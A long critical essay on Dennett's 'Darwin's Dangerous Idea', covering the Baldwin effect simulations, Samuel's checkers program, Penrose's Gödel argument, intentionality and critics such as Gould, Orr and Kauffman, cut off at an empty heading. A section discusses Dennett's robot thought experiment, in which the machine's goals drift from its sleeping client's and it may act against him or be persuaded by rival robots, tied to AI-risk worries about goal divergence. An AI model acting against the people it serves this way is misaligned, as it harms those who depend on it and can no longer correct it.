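Twenty connections that can each be right or wrong have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, arrangements. Without learning, only about one genotype in a million succeeds, so a population of 1,000 would produce one about once in a thousand generations on average. With learning, an organism has a chance if none of its genes are wrong. The probability of that is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.003, so about three of the first thousand organisms could learn the answer.

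Most of those three will run out of trials. An organism with no wrong genes has about thirteen plastic ones on average, which gives 8,192 possible settings. Allowing for variation in that number, about one organism in 1,800 succeeds in the first generation. Belew, who treats every organism as having ten plastic genes, estimates two in 1,000. On either estimate, the first success should come within a few generations.

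After that, the wrong genes quickly died out, because only organisms without any ever succeeded, and a successful organism could leave up to twenty times as many offspring as a failure. The correct genes spread because an organism with fewer switches to set finishes sooner. When Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) repeated the simulation in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, this took well under fifty generations.

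But the correct genes never took over completely, and many plastic ones remained. An organism with three plastic genes needs about eight trials to find the answer, which lowers its fitness from 20 to about 19.85. That loss is less than one per cent, so selection against the last few plastic genes is very weak. The learned arrangement became partly inborn because organisms that found the answer sooner received a fitness bonus. Without that bonus, selection would not have favoured replacing any plastic gene in an organism that was bound to learn the answer.

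Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that their population found the answer after producing far fewer than a million organisms. They concluded that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism, and uses far fewer resources. But a thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make a million guesses in one generation, which is nearly as many as there are arrangements. A million random guesses would be expected to hit the right one about once, so random guessing is enough to explain the first success. Learning makes that success come early by fitting that many guesses into a single generation, and selection can then build on it.

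Hinton and Nowlan's model is extremely simple, as they said themselves. Real genes don't each control one connection, and the organisms must already have evolved the ability to recognise the good arrangement when they find it. But the organisms learn by guessing at random, which is a poor method. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* hardly counts it as learning. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a better method would only strengthen their case.

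### Populations that managed without learning

Hinton and Nowlan also ran the problem without learning, and no population ever solved it. They thought mating was the reason. Even if an organism with all twenty correct genes appeared, it would have to mate with one that lacked them, which would break up the combination. They calculated that the organism would leave, on average, less than one offspring as good as itself. Maynard Smith agreed with them the same year, and almost everyone else did too for a long time.

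Santos and colleagues redid the calculation and got a different answer. The offspring takes its genes from the correct parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. If only the last gene comes from the other parent, there is an even chance that it is right. If the last two do, the chance that both are right is one in four, and so on. Averaged over the nineteen possible points, the chance of a perfect offspring is about 1 in 19. But the correct organism has twenty times the normal fitness, so it mates about twenty times for each time an ordinary organism mates. It can therefore expect 20/19 perfect offspring, or slightly more than one, from the matings in which it supplies the first stretch of genes. When all its matings are counted, the figure approaches two in a large population, and the correct combination spreads very fast once it exists.

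They then ran 100 populations of 1,000 organisms that could not learn. In 14 of them, the correct combination took over within 150 generations. The main obstacle was that chance could eliminate the correct form of even one gene early on, before the full combination appeared, and the population could never recover it because the model has no mutations. This happened less often in larger populations. With 10,170 organisms, success was about 99 per cent certain. With 100,000, it took 28 generations on average, about as long as the original learners needed.

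Santos and colleagues call the 1987 claim untenable. They are right that the problem can be solved without learning, but the claim that learning saves time is still partly true. Populations of 1,000 learners found the answer in well under fifty generations. Populations of non-learners of the same size usually failed, and those that succeeded took 174 generations on average.

The advantage of learning depends heavily on the parameters, and Belew had already remarked that Hinton and Nowlan chose theirs carefully. Learning helps when the number of trials roughly matches the number of switch settings a typical organism faces, and when the population is small compared with the number of possible genotypes. Santos and colleagues found no clear benefit with sixteen genes, 250 trials and 2,500 organisms. With thirty genes and still only 1,000 trials, even an enormous population of learners would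 need more than a thousand generations.

Their figures also imply that a new organism is worth about ten learning trials on this problem. A thousand learners can make a million trials per generation, and 100,000 non-learners do equally well, though each tests only the design it was born with. Learning is still more efficient if the effort and risk of a trial amount to less than a tenth of what it takes to produce an organism. That is plausible for a bird that pecks at a shell and much less so for an animal that tries unfamiliar mushrooms.

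The same work offers some support for sex as a crane. An asexual population without mutations contains only the genotypes it started with, so it needs roughly a million or more organisms to have a good chance of including the right one. A sexual population needs only about ten thousand, because mating keeps producing new combinations. The lack of mutations exaggerates the difference, since a real asexual species can produce new genotypes by mutation. The result is still surprising, since experts had considered the problem hopeless for sexual species because sex breaks up good combinations.

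### Boosters and sceptics

Biologists and philosophers had been arguing about the Baldwin effect for some time when Dennett (2003) wrote the chapter *The Baldwin Effect: A Crane, Not a Skyhook*. In it, he recalled that he had included the effect in a 1991 book on consciousness. He had thought it a "little-appreciated, but no longer controversial" detail of orthodox Darwinism because he believed that Hinton and Nowlan, along with Maynard Smith, had shown how it worked.

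The chapter appeared in *Evolution and Learning*, edited by Bruce Weber and David Depew, which opens with a part called "Baldwin boosters, Baldwin skeptics". Depew, quoted in Wikipedia (2015), says the boosters are looking for one of Dennett's cranes. He describes them as typically evolutionary psychologists who want to know how a population could get, by trial and error, to a hard-to-find place from which brain, language and mind could evolve rapidly together.

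Griffiths, a sceptic writing in the same volume, accepts Simpson's verdict that the effect is possible and may have happened, but has no great consequences for evolutionary theory. He thinks much of its appeal comes from a confused hope that it lets mind direct evolution. Unless one already believes that minds are immaterial, it is no more remarkable that intelligence has influenced later evolution than that plants did so by filling the air with oxygen.

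Dennett could agree with all of that, since it is what he means by saying that the effect is not a skyhook. He and Griffiths disagree about how much the effect matters. Griffiths thinks that learning affects evolution mainly through niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings and the changed surroundings then alter which traits are useful. Australian eucalypts, for example, have features that encourage bushfires, and they have evolved to thrive in forests that burn. A custom that animals pass on by imitation can likewise affect how their descendants' genes evolve, without the custom ever becoming inborn. Griffiths finds this idea in Baldwin's own writings, where it gets more attention than the Baldwin effect. Niche construction may well be the more important process, but it is not necessarily a crane, because changing the direction of evolution can make any particular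 design arrive sooner, later or never.

Learning can also slow genetic change. If all the animals in a population learn a skill equally quickly, those with better genes for it have no advantage for selection to act on. The plastic genes left over in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation are a mild case of this. The delay hardly mattered there because the learners had already solved the problem, but it would matter if they no longer had time to learn.

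Santos and colleagues found no clear case of the Baldwin effect in nature more than a century after Baldwin proposed it. They discuss a claim about dark-eyed juncos, small North American birds that established a new population on the coast of California, perhaps because they could adjust their breeding season to the conditions there. That would illustrate the first of Simpson's steps, but it would not show that the change in breeding season later became genetic.

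### How a proposed crane could fail

People could easily come to use "crane" as praise for any feature of a successful lineage. Dennett's definition partly prevents this by requiring a demonstration. For the speed condition, that means a fair comparison of how quickly a process finds a solution with and without the supposed crane. If the process without it finds an equally good solution just as soon, the feature is not a crane for that problem.

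Santos and colleagues ran this kind of test on learning, and the answer depended on population size. It also depends on what one counts, since learning saves many generations in a population of 1,000 but far less work if every trial is included. Anyone who calls something a crane should therefore say what problem it helps with, under what conditions, and whether it saves generations, organisms or energy. Without those details, almost any result could seem to confirm the claim.

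The origin condition is much harder to fail. "Retrospectively explicable" allows any sound explanation that somebody works out afterwards, and nobody can show that one will never be found. This makes the test asymmetric, and some critics consider "skyhook" a polemical label. Suppose biologists found that useful mutations appeared more often when a species needed them. That might look like a skyhook, but it would count as a crane if somebody discovered an evolved mechanism behind it. Dennett says this has happened to one supposed skyhook after another, and he takes it as a sign that Darwin was right. The record is good enough to make that inference reasonable, provided that nobody counts a marvel as a crane before it has been explained.

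Genetic engineering easily meets these standards for a crane, if one accepts that engineers evolved. Calling the merger that produced eukaryotic cells a crane is a historical judgement, because nobody can test the claim by rerunning the history of life without that merger. Good evidence for the Baldwin effect in nature would be a behaviour that ancestors had to learn and their descendants are born with, along with a similar population that could not learn the behaviour and evolved it later or not at all.

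## Where Dennett placed artificial intelligence

Dennett's two conditions for a crane apply to machines as well as to animals. A learning program meets the first if it speeds up the search for good designs, and it meets the second because people wrote it, so no miracle is needed to explain its origin. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett also uses artificial intelligence (AI) to defend the step in his argument that readers resist most, the claim that human minds came from mindless processes.

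Dennett describes two routes to that claim. The historical route is evolution, in which things without purposes gave rise to things with purposes by steps so small that nobody could say where purpose began. The other route starts from a mind as it works today. Each part of a brain is far stupider than the whole person, and the smallest parts, the molecules, understand nothing. Dennett thinks that such parts, properly organised, are all a mind needs. AI researchers test this when they try to build intelligence out of simple mechanisms.

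He also thought that the same people tended to dislike both ideas. Language Log's *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism* takes its title from his remark about this, and reprints his account of a debate he hosted at Tufts in 1978. Noam Chomsky said that psychology would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all, in which case he would rather read Jane Austen. Marvin Minsky replied that there was a third possibility, that psychology might be like engineering. Dennett came to believe that many humanists find this possibility repugnant, which may be true but does not answer their arguments.

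### A program that learned checkers

Dennett's candidate for the first AI program is a checkers player that IBM researcher Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s and ran at night on otherwise idle computers. Dennett says that it threw out versions of itself that lost and tried "new mutations that were mindlessly generated", which he calls "a strikingly classical process of Darwinian evolution". Samuel's original paper describes a rather different process.

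Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position. The score was a sum of terms. Each term measured a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move, and had a weight that determined how much it counted. Samuel didn't know which features mattered most, so he gave the program 38 terms, of which it used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

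He then had the program play against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its scoring formula during a game, while Beta kept its formula fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of the leading term in Alpha's formula to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck in a bad line of development.

The contest between Alpha and Beta resembles natural selection, but Alpha's changes, unlike mutations, were based on its apparent scoring errors. Suppose Alpha gives a position a score of 5. One move later, it looks ahead from the new position and gets a score of 9. The first score was probably too low by 4, a difference Samuel called delta. The program kept a record of how often each term had pulled the score in the same direction as delta. Terms with a good record gained weight, and a term that usually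 pulled the wrong way had its sign reversed.

The program didn't replace terms at random either. After every move it put a mark against the active term with the poorest record. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list and the term at the top took its place, so a rejected term would be expected to return after 176 moves. Alpha calculated its corrections from its own errors, whereas mutations occur without regard to what would help the organism. *Samuel's Checkers Player*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this tuning of weights as the first successful use of what is now called reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to how well it is doing. The handover to Beta is closer to Lamarck's account of evolution than to Darwin's, because Beta inherited what Alpha had learned in play.

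The difference affects speed. Selection alone would have given the program one result per game, a win or a loss. Samuel's games averaged 34 moves a side, and about 20 of those moves led to a change in the formula. That helps explain how the program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better than its author.

Dennett quotes Samuel's description of Alpha's adjustments, so he knew about them. He was using "Darwinian" for any process that tries things out and keeps what works. His broader point still holds, since subtracting one score from another takes no understanding, and a program that outplays its programmer is a good counterexample to the saying that computers can only do what they are told. But the example doesn't show that blind variation is enough.

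The program also depended on what Samuel built into it. He wrote all 38 terms, and admitted that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also fixed its goal by adding a separate term for being ahead in pieces, which he did not let learning alter. If he had given that term the wrong sign, the program would have got better at losing. Without the term, Alpha could have made its scores agree perfectly by measuring something useless that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

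The program's playing strength was modest. In one series, its play was "extremely poor" for the first seven games and better than average after 28, though it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. Dennett mentions its famous 1962 victory over Robert Nealey, whom he calls a checkers champion, and quotes Nealey's remark that no human being had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

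The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind Chinook, a far stronger checkers program. Nealey called himself a master, but his tournament results never justified it, and he didn't win even the Connecticut championship until 1966. His game against the program was heading for a draw until he moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program have a king. The program then blundered badly too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won the rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not outplay masters.

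Dennett knew that enthusiasm for Samuel's methods had faded when researchers tried them on harder problems, and he attributed their early success largely to the simplicity of checkers. Schaeffer's evidence suggests that even checkers was too hard for the program at the highest level of play.

### The Library of Toshiba

Some critics thought that mathematics limited what such programs could do. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, with fixed rules of proof, can yield every truth of arithmetic. For any such system, he could construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove it, so the sentence is true. Alan Turing later showed, in effect, that every such proof procedure is equivalent to a computer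 program.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used this result against AI in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His argument starts by supposing that some program captures everything mathematicians do when they recognise truths. If the program is sound, meaning that it never proves a falsehood, there is a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. But a mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true, so the program does not capture everything mathematicians do. The same argument applies to any other program, and Penrose concluded that human understanding is not a matter of running a program.

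Dennett answers with another of his imaginary libraries, this one containing every string of 0s and 1s up to eight million digits long. He imagines running each string as a program on his old Toshiba laptop. Nearly all would do nothing, but a tiny fraction would do something interesting, such as play chess or process words. A tiny fraction of those would try to prove truths of arithmetic, and a still smaller fraction would do so consistently. Gödel's theorem applies only to this last group, and it shows only that none of them can prove every truth of arithmetic. It doesn't rule out a program that is very good at telling true sentences from false ones but sometimes makes mistakes.

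The undefeated chess programs on that laptop show the mistake. A computer that keeps winning is still running a program, even if no practical procedure guarantees checkmate. Dennett thinks mathematicians' brains may likewise run programs that evolved for survival and turn out to be good at mathematics.

Penrose considered two replies of this kind, that mathematicians might use a program too complicated for anyone to know, or one that is only approximately sound. He found the first far-fetched because mathematicians can break their arguments into simple, obvious steps. Dennett answered that the steps may be simple while the machinery that lets a person take them is enormously complicated and hidden from that person. Penrose rejected the second because mathematicians insist on rigour. Dennett replied that rigour belongs mostly to the profession. Individual mathematicians make mistakes, publish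 them and rely on colleagues to find them, so the community is far more reliable than any of its members.

Another weakness in Penrose's argument is that the mathematician has to know that the formal system is consistent, and nobody is likely to know that about a vast program built by evolution. A Gödel sentence is true only if the system it belongs to is consistent. A sufficiently strong system can itself prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, so the mathematician can go further than the system only by knowing that it is consistent.

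Penrose made a second argument in a later book, *Shadows of the Mind*. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) says that most readers ignored this argument and that it is much more interesting than the first. Roughly, it derives a contradiction from supposing that mathematicians know both that they are sound and that a particular program describes them. This doesn't refute Dennett's position, since he thinks that mathematicians are not perfectly sound and could not identify the program anyway.

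Dennett spent a week with Penrose at a workshop in northern Sweden in 1993. By then Penrose had accepted that heuristic programs are algorithms and might be impressively good at finding truths, but he hoped that a future theory of quantum gravity would explain how brains do something more. Dennett came away thinking that Penrose had been looking for a skyhook and would settle for a new crane, but had probably not found one. Dennett's reply shows that Gödel's theorem is no reason to deny that brains run heuristic programs, though it doesn't prove that they do.

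Penrose could still say that a machine can give the right answers without understanding them. Dennett asks how anyone would distinguish grasping a truth from guessing it. Somebody could train a parrot to say "true" or "false" when certain symbols appeared on a blackboard, and it isn't clear how many correct answers in a row would show that the parrot had an immaterial mind.

Correct answers alone can't settle whether a machine understands. Better evidence would be the ability to explain the main idea of a proof, adapt it to related problems, and say where a subtly faulty version goes wrong. Dennett would count such abilities as understanding, since he thinks that is what understanding consists of and that it comes in degrees. Some philosophers would say that even a machine with all these abilities was only handling symbols whose meaning people had supplied.

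### The robot and its sleeping client

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way one thing can be about another. A shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it and somebody will read it, so its intentionality is derived. A shopper's thought about milk seems to be about milk without anyone having to write or read it, and philosophers call this original intentionality. John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that artifacts can have only derived intentionality. Searle went further and said that an aeroplane's wings really are for flying, because engineers intended them to be, but that an eagle's are not.

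Dennett first argues that meaning can explain what even a dull machine does. He imagines two computers joined by a wire. One button on the first computer always lights a red lamp on the second, and another always lights a green one, but the signal in the wire is different every time. Scientists can trace every electrical step without discovering what the "red" signals have in common. The programmers then explain that the first machine sends a true English sentence for red and a false one for green, and that the second checks each sentence against its own separately compiled store of facts. Describing the circuits can't explain the pattern without referring to truth.

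Searle and Fodor could reply that the machines' sentences were about the world only because the programmers' thoughts were. Dennett answers with a second story, in which someone who wants to see the year 2401 arranges to spend the intervening centuries frozen in a capsule. Somebody might build a motorway through a fixed shelter, so the client has the capsule put inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete for the same supplies, so the client's robot has to judge whom to trust and when to form alliances. Since the client will be asleep, the robot also has to make its own plans and set its own intermediate goals.

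The robot's preferences all develop from those the client gave it, but they may diverge from the originals. Dennett says the robot might spend a century on some ill-advised project, or another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. It might act against the client's interests and even destroy itself.

Dennett then argues that anyone who calls the robot's goals merely derived, because someone built it to protect a client, should say the same about people. On Dawkins's account, which Dennett accepts, bodies are survival machines that evolved because they carried genes safely into the next generation. The reader can therefore conclude either that human and robot meaning are both derived, or that both are real even though humans and robots were designed for something else's benefit. Dennett prefers the second conclusion, and finds it inspiring that creatures built to serve genes can come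 to care about other things.

The argument works against anyone who thinks that artifacts lack real meaning because of their origin. It is less effective against Searle, who can refuse the comparison. He could say that genes have no purposes for humans to borrow, and that human thoughts have meaning because of something brains do. Dennett complains that Searle never says what that something is. The complaint is fair, but it shifts the dispute to what brains do, which the robot story can't settle.

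The philosopher Fred Dretske made a more moderate objection. He thought an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it through its own dealings with the world. Dennett thought this partly right, because a robot that has coped with many surprises has shown that it can respond sensibly to new ones. But he denied that borrowed meaning becomes original at any particular moment, just as he denied that there was a first living thing essentially different from what came before it.

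The story also describes a machine escaping its maker's purpose and the conditions that allow this. The maker has to give the robot general goals because nobody can foresee its circumstances. The robot meets other agents that have reason to mislead it, and the client can't correct it. None of this requires malice, and Dennett tells the reader not to assume that the robot is conscious or has free will. In Samuel's program, a goal with the wrong sign would have been the programmer's mistake from the start, but the robot can go wrong even if its builder set the original goals correctly.

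One of the main concerns of later writers on AI risk is that a machine's goals may diverge from its maker's. In 1995 Dennett mentioned this divergence only as evidence of autonomy and didn't ask what it would mean for the client, or for anyone else in the robot's way. His story also doesn't show how likely such a divergence is, because he stipulated the four centuries, the rival robots and the sleeping client.

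### From clueless machines to counterfeit people

In articles from 2009 and 2012, Dennett returned to the anonymous critic of 1868, who had also accused Darwin of a "strange inversion of reasoning". He argued that Turing had made the same inversion. In Turing's youth a computer was a person who did calculations, and it seemed obvious that the job required knowing some arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the job without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and thought evolution and computing had both shown it was possible.

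His later warnings draw on the same idea. If a machine can be competent without comprehending anything, people who see it perform well may wrongly assume that it understands. By 1995 he had seen this happen with his Toshiba laptop, which had a stripped-down version of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple conversation program. Some people who tried it decided that a human being must be answering, perhaps through a mobile phone hidden in the laptop.

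In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, Dennett (2015) compared the fear that superintelligent machines would take over the world to an urban legend. He granted that such a takeover might be possible in principle but thought the fear of it distracted people from a more pressing problem. The real danger, he wrote, was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Doctors, for example, would come to rely on diagnostic systems that outperformed them, and a doctor who overruled such a system would risk a malpractice suit. Each such step makes sense, so people could give up control of their affairs without deciding to. He saw nothing wrong with delegating mental drudgery as long as people kept up their own skills and didn't overestimate what the machines understood.

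That warning depends on a gap between what machines can do and what people trust them to do. More capable machines would narrow that gap, but they wouldn't remove the danger to the client in the robot story, which comes from the robot's ability to plan, bargain and look after itself.

In 2019 Dennett summed up his advice as "tools, not colleagues". He still thought that artificial agents with minds of their own were possible, but saw no need for them and good reasons not to make them. One reason was that a machine has too little to lose to make a believable promise. He was advising engineers not to build anything like the robot he had asked readers to imagine in 1995, which formed alliances.

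By 2023 he was more alarmed. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic on 16 May, Dennett (2023) accused companies that use AI to generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling these imitations "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and human freedom. He wanted the law to treat them like counterfeit money, with penalties for making them and for passing them on. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), a blog post that supports the proposal, quotes his argument that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls people's attention can exploit their fears until they give in.

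Dennett also argued in evolutionary terms that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce, because the ones best at getting people to copy them will spread. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Schliesser (2023) called Dennett's essay alarmist and noticed how scathing it was about the AI community, where Dennett had many admirers. He thought it went against Dennett's "rather sunny disposition".

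Two weeks after the essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Dennett signed it, and the Center lists him as an emeritus professor at Tufts. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The one-sentence statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so his signature doesn't show that he had come to believe in the takeover he mocked in 2015.

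From the ELIZA program onwards, Dennett worried that people credit machines with more understanding than they have. In 2015 he feared that people would fool themselves about useful tools, and in 2023 that companies and governments would fool them on purpose. He also came to take the worst outcome more seriously. In 2015 he called alarm about a machine takeover a distraction, but eight years later he signed a warning about extinction. His remarks on reproduction brought him back to part of the danger in the robot story, since a system that spreads because people keep copying it may no longer serve its maker's purpose.

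## Critics who say natural selection does less of the design work

Dennett's account of minds and machines assumes that natural selection had done a great deal of design work before there were any minds to help. Several critics who accept evolution think he gives selection too much credit. Their quarrel with him ran together three claims:

- All design has a natural history, in which simpler things led up to it.
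- Natural selection is the only source of design.
- Most traits of organisms are adaptations, meaning that selection favoured them for what they do.

A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A letter to The New York Review of Books quotes Helena Cronin, who had pointed out a similar confusion in Gould. He announced one fundamental question about evolution but asked two: to what extent natural selection is the only cause of change, and whether every feature must be an adaptation.

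### Gould's assortment of cranes

Gould agreed that selection made eyes for seeing and feet for moving, and said he knew of no other mechanism that could. But he thought much of the history of life had little to do with good design. Selection's power to make a working eye doesn't explain why there are more than 500,000 species of beetle and fewer than fifty of priapulid worms, or why mammals outlived the dinosaurs. Small animals may be better at surviving a catastrophe, and mammals may have been small because they couldn't compete with dinosaurs at larger sizes. If so, mammals survived the meteor strike because they had been weaker competitors in ordinary times.

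Gould also stressed how little freedom some lineages have in how they evolve. Insects and vertebrates have evolved separately for at least 500 million years, yet versions of the same genes lay out their bodies from front to back. Gould thought these genes were more likely to have lasted because animals have to build their bodies along old pathways than because nothing better is possible.

His most famous argument concerns by-products. In 1979 he and the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared organisms to the basilica of San Marco in Venice. A dome that rests on arches leaves tapering spaces between them, which they called spandrels. At San Marco, mosaics fill these spaces beautifully, but nobody built the dome to have somewhere to put mosaics. Living things have by-products too. Blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, so redness needs no advantage to explain it. Maynard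 Smith, who had organised the symposium where Gould presented the paper, wrote in The New York Review of Books that it had a healthy effect because it made biologists find evidence for their stories. Some of those stories were bad, such as the suggestion that flamingos are pink to hide them against the sunset.

Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, attacks the architectural example, explaining that the structures at San Marco are pendentives, one of several ways to support a dome and probably the best. If "spandrel" just means whatever fills the gap, something has to go there, but the builder still has to choose what. He seems to be right about Venice, but a poor example doesn't refute the idea of a by-product. The redness of blood is still a by-product that serves no purpose.

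Dennett's better reply was that he had never believed every trait to be an adaptation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that Gould had misquoted him. Dennett had written that adaptationist thinking, rather than adaptation, plays a crucial role in analysing every biological event. Asking what a thing is for is a method, and the answer may be "nothing". He also accepted that comets and other catastrophes could be the main cause of particular events. Gould complained that the letter answered none of his arguments.

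The letter answers the charge that Dennett saw adaptations everywhere. But Dennett had also written that the algorithmic level best accounts for "the diversity of species", and Gould's objection to that claim is strong. The number of beetle species depends on how often lineages split and which ones survived, as well as on how well adapted beetles are.

Gould proposed that evolution has "an assortment of basic cranes". He allowed that natural selection might be the biggest, but he also counted neutral change, developmental constraints, and punctuated equilibrium, the pattern in which species stay much the same for long periods and new ones branch off quickly. He used "crane" more loosely than Dennett, whose cranes have to speed up the search for good designs. Gould's list includes much of evolution that an account of design leaves out, but it doesn't offer another explanation for how complex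 organs such as eyes are built.

### Complexity through neutral change

Both Gould and the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr, who reviewed Dennett's book twice in 1996, were astonished that it never discussed Motoo Kimura. Kimura's neutral theory holds that most of the changes in DNA that spread through a species make no difference to survival and spread by luck. The arithmetic is simple. A population of *N* animals has 2*N* copies of each gene. If each copy has a chance *u* of a neutral mutation, 2*Nu* such mutations appear in every generation. Each has one chance in 2*N* of eventually replacing all the other copies. So the rate at which neutral mutations take over is

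2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

and the size of the population makes no difference.

Selection makes a useful mutation much more likely to spread through a whole population. In a population of 10,000, a neutral mutation has a one in 20,000 chance of doing so, while one that gives a one per cent advantage has about a one in fifty chance. Orr therefore objected when Dennett wrote that random change is faster than selection. Dennett admitted that he had put it badly. He had meant that random change moves a genome away from its starting point faster, not that it reaches a particular design sooner. It can do this because there are so many neutral mutations.

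Dennett said he had left out Kimura's neutral theory because it is about changes in DNA sequence, while his book was about design. Orr had guessed this reason. It was a fair reason to omit the theory as Kimura stated it, but biologists have since found that neutral change can also add working parts to a molecular machine.

A copying error can duplicate one of a cell's genes. Either copy can then lose one of its abilities without harm, as long as the other copy keeps it. If each loses a different ability, the cell needs both genes to do what one did before. The cell has become more complicated without working any better, through a process biologists call constructive neutral evolution.

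In 2012 Joseph Thornton's group at the University of Oregon tested a case of this kind. Cells make some of their compartments acidic with a molecular pump that includes a ring of six proteins. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals but three in fungi, because one gene was duplicated long ago. The researchers worked out the probable sequence of the original protein by comparing living species, then made its gene and put it into yeast that lacked both modern versions. The yeast grew, so the one ancient protein could do the work of its two descendants. Each descendant had lost the ability to fit beside certain neighbours in the ring, and a single mutation was enough to reproduce each loss.

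Selection now keeps both proteins, since yeast does badly without either. That explains why the third kind of protein persists but not why the ring acquired it. We can't infer from one pump how often this happens, but an engineer who took this pump apart and assumed that each added part was an improvement would be wrong.

### Orr on selection outside biology

Orr wondered why Dennett cared so much about adaptation in animals when his larger aim was to apply Darwin's idea to culture. Selection might have shaped every organ in the body and still have little to do with songs or moral codes. Dennett connects the two through substrate neutrality, the principle that an algorithm works in any material that can carry it out.

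Orr's counterexample was blending inheritance, which Darwin had assumed. If parents paired at random, blending would halve the variation in each generation, leaving less than a thousandth after ten generations. Orr concluded that the substrate matters a great deal.

Dennett replied that Orr had confused the material with the code. Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance without knowing what genes were made of, and blending would stop selection in a computer too. This is correct, but it means that selection works in any medium provided the medium preserves variations well enough, and someone still has to show that human minds do this for ideas. People who copy a chain letter word for word probably do, but a person who hears three versions of a story and tells a fourth that mixes them is doing something closer to blending.

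Orr said we know too little about how people hold ideas in their heads to conclude that culture must be Darwinian. Dennett answered that the founders of population genetics knew equally little about how bodies hold genes. But those founders had Mendel's rules, and Maynard Smith worried that nobody has corresponding rules for memes.

Orr also thought the concept of meme fitness was circular, because people call a meme fit only when it is already common. Dennett's answer was stronger here. An idea can spread without being true or useful, and we can often explain why. For example, if rhyming proverbs are easier to remember, a psychologist can predict that they will outlast unrhymed ones and then test the prediction.

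Dennett's claims for memes varied in strength. In the Times Higher Education interview *Evolution of Dan*, he admitted that there was not much evidence for them yet, but valued them as a reminder that culture has no miraculous powers. In *The Evolution of Culture*, he says that "cultures evolve" is a truism in one sense and a speculative theory in others. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of his last big book on the subject, finds that he let nearly every interesting feature of natural selection vary when he applied it to culture, which made it hard to say what the theory predicts.

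The Marxist theorist Callinicos (1996) raises a related objection in *Darwin, Materialism and Evolution*, though he liked Dennett's book and sided with him against Gould on several points. He argues that nature has levels, such as the physical, the living and the social, and that a mechanism at one level need not operate at the next. Dennett had discussed theories in which universes evolve, but conceded that they involve no struggle for existence. Callinicos reasonably asks how much of Darwin's theory is left without that struggle. Darwinian explanation may suit culture better than cosmology, but applying it to culture also needs its own evidence.

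### Kauffman's free order

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in *The Origins of Order* (1993) that much of the order in living things arises on its own, before selection acts. He imagined a network of genes, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule turns each gene on or off depending on the states of certain other genes. Kauffman chose both the connections and the rules at random.

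A network of 100 genes has 2<sup>100</sup> possible patterns, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Because the rules are fixed, the network must eventually return to an earlier pattern and then repeat the same cycle for ever. The cycle is typically around 10<sup>15</sup> patterns long if every gene depends on all the others, but Kauffman found cycles of about ten patterns when each gene depends on only two. He had not adjusted the network to make it orderly, and it had not undergone selection.

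Kauffman compared the cycles a network can fall into with the types of cell in a body, which have the same genes but use them differently. In his simulations, the number of cycles grew roughly as the square root of the number of genes. For 100,000 genes, a common estimate for humans at the time, that gives 316, close to the few hundred cell types that biologists counted. This match has not lasted, because humans turned out to have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and in 2003 the physicists Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that the number of cycles grows much faster than Kauffman thought. His more basic finding, that sparsely connected random networks tend to be stable, has held up better.

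Dennett welcomed Kauffman's work. He recommended it in the preface to his book and called Kauffman a "Meta-Engineer" in a section heading. Dennett thought Kauffman had helped to explain why design can evolve at all, by finding conditions that any design process must meet, whether an engineer or natural selection carries it out. Selection can improve a network only if most small changes have small effects. In a chaotic network, a single mutation might upset everything earlier selection had achieved.

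This reply relies on a distinction between order and design. A snowflake has order but no function, and Dennett presents Darwin as needing only order and time to explain design. But a cell that stays a liver cell is useful to the organism. If its stability comes largely from the mathematics of networks, selection didn't have to produce it. Kauffman's result, where it applies to real cells, therefore counts against the claim that selection is the only source of useful organisation.

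### Chomsky on language and Nagel on mind

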